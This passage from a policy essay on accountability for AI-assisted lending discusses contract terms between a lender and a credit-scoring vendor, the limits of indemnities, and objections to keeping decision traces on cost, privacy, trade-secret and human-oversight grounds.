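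### What the vendor and lender should agree

The lender can only build the trace if the vendor cooperates. European data protection law requires a company to include audit rights in its contract with a *processor*, a firm that handles personal data on its instructions, as Singh and colleagues point out. But a credit agency usually decides for itself how to process data, so the lender may have to negotiate for these rights. A useful contract would cover:

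- **records**, with a shared case number, the same retention period for both companies and notice before the vendor changes its model;
- **audits**, including the right to run test cases through current and past versions;
- **complaints**, with a duty to preserve the relevant records and a deadline for answering questions;
- **missing records**, for which the company that should have kept them would pay unless it could show that its component was not the cause.

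Many contracts rely on an indemnity instead. Suppose the vendor has agreed to cover every claim connected with its score, and a court orders the lender to pay the applicant €10,000. The vendor reimburses the lender, but it would have done so even if the score had been correct and the lender's model had processed it incorrectly, so no one can tell from the payment what went wrong. The supplier may still be matching people without checking addresses, and the lender has less reason to investigate because it has got its money back.

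An indemnity may also cover less than it seems to. If the contract caps it at the vendor's annual fee of €50,000 and 46 applicants each win €10,000, the lender has to pay the other €410,000. Colorado voids some indemnity clauses in discrimination cases.

Indemnities are still useful for deciding in advance who bears a loss. The companies could make payment depend on a joint investigation and divide the loss according to its findings. The applicant normally can't enforce an agreement between the two companies. But the patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth could rely on promises of a doctor's review in their plan documents. A lender could similarly promise applicants an investigation in its terms with them.

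### Objections to keeping a trace

The main burden is staff time. If recording a first judgment adds one minute to each of 100,000 applications a year, the total is about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. The lender could reduce this by using the full procedure only for a random sample and for cases the model recommends refusing, though underwriters would then learn that most of the files they see are likely refusals. Carmakers already face a comparable demand. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), cybersecurity rules require end-to-end traceability for vehicle software, while AI agents in power grids, robotics and communication networks have no equivalent requirement.

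Privacy is a more serious concern, because a trace gathers an applicant's finances in one place. The lender can store her bank statements separately, restrict who may open them, and put only their hashes in the permanent log. It can then delete the statements when it no longer needs them without breaking the chain. If she has kept her own copies, comparing their hashes with those in the log will still show whether they are the files the underwriter opened. Deletion limits what an investigator can replay, so the lender should keep the statements at least until the deadline for a complaint.

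The underwriter has a privacy interest too. A manager could turn the record of her screen time into a speed target, or use her overrides to mark her as difficult. Ye warns that detailed records can enable surveillance and crude judgments about effort. Ye also cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. An underwriter who fears the log might paste a file into a private chatbot, and the trace would then omit what influenced her decision most. The lender could reduce this risk by keeping individual timings out of performance reviews.

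A trace often doesn't have to expose trade secrets, though vendors will object that it does. The vendor can rerun a corrected case itself and return only the new score. It can also give the lender a hash of its model at the time of the original decision, so that any later substitution can be detected. If the two sides still disagree, an independent auditor can inspect the model in confidence. The applicant would have to trust that auditor, as she has to trust the court or regulator under the European ruling on trade secrets.

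Institutions can also keep provenance records to defend themselves against blame, as Singh and colleagues note. An underwriter who knows that a court may read her reasons has a motive to choose safe phrases such as "overall risk profile". If the same phrase appears in 900 of 1,000 refusals, it probably doesn't describe her actual reasoning. Automatic logs of what was on her screen are harder to slant than written reasons. An outsider should also choose which files to check.

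Even an accurate and complete trace shows only where a judgment came from, not whether anyone agreed with it. In the sample case, the underwriter changed her decision within 35 seconds of seeing the score. She may have found the default convincing or stopped trying to challenge it, and the trace would contain the same entries either way.

Ye proposes checkpoints where a person must be able to explain a judgment, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting it. At the lender, someone outside the underwriter's chain of command could pick five of her refusals each month and ask her to defend them using the applicants' documents. People can invent good reasons afterwards, so a fluent answer proves little. If she can't give any reason beyond the score, she probably didn't make the decision, and the head of consumer lending should reopen the case.
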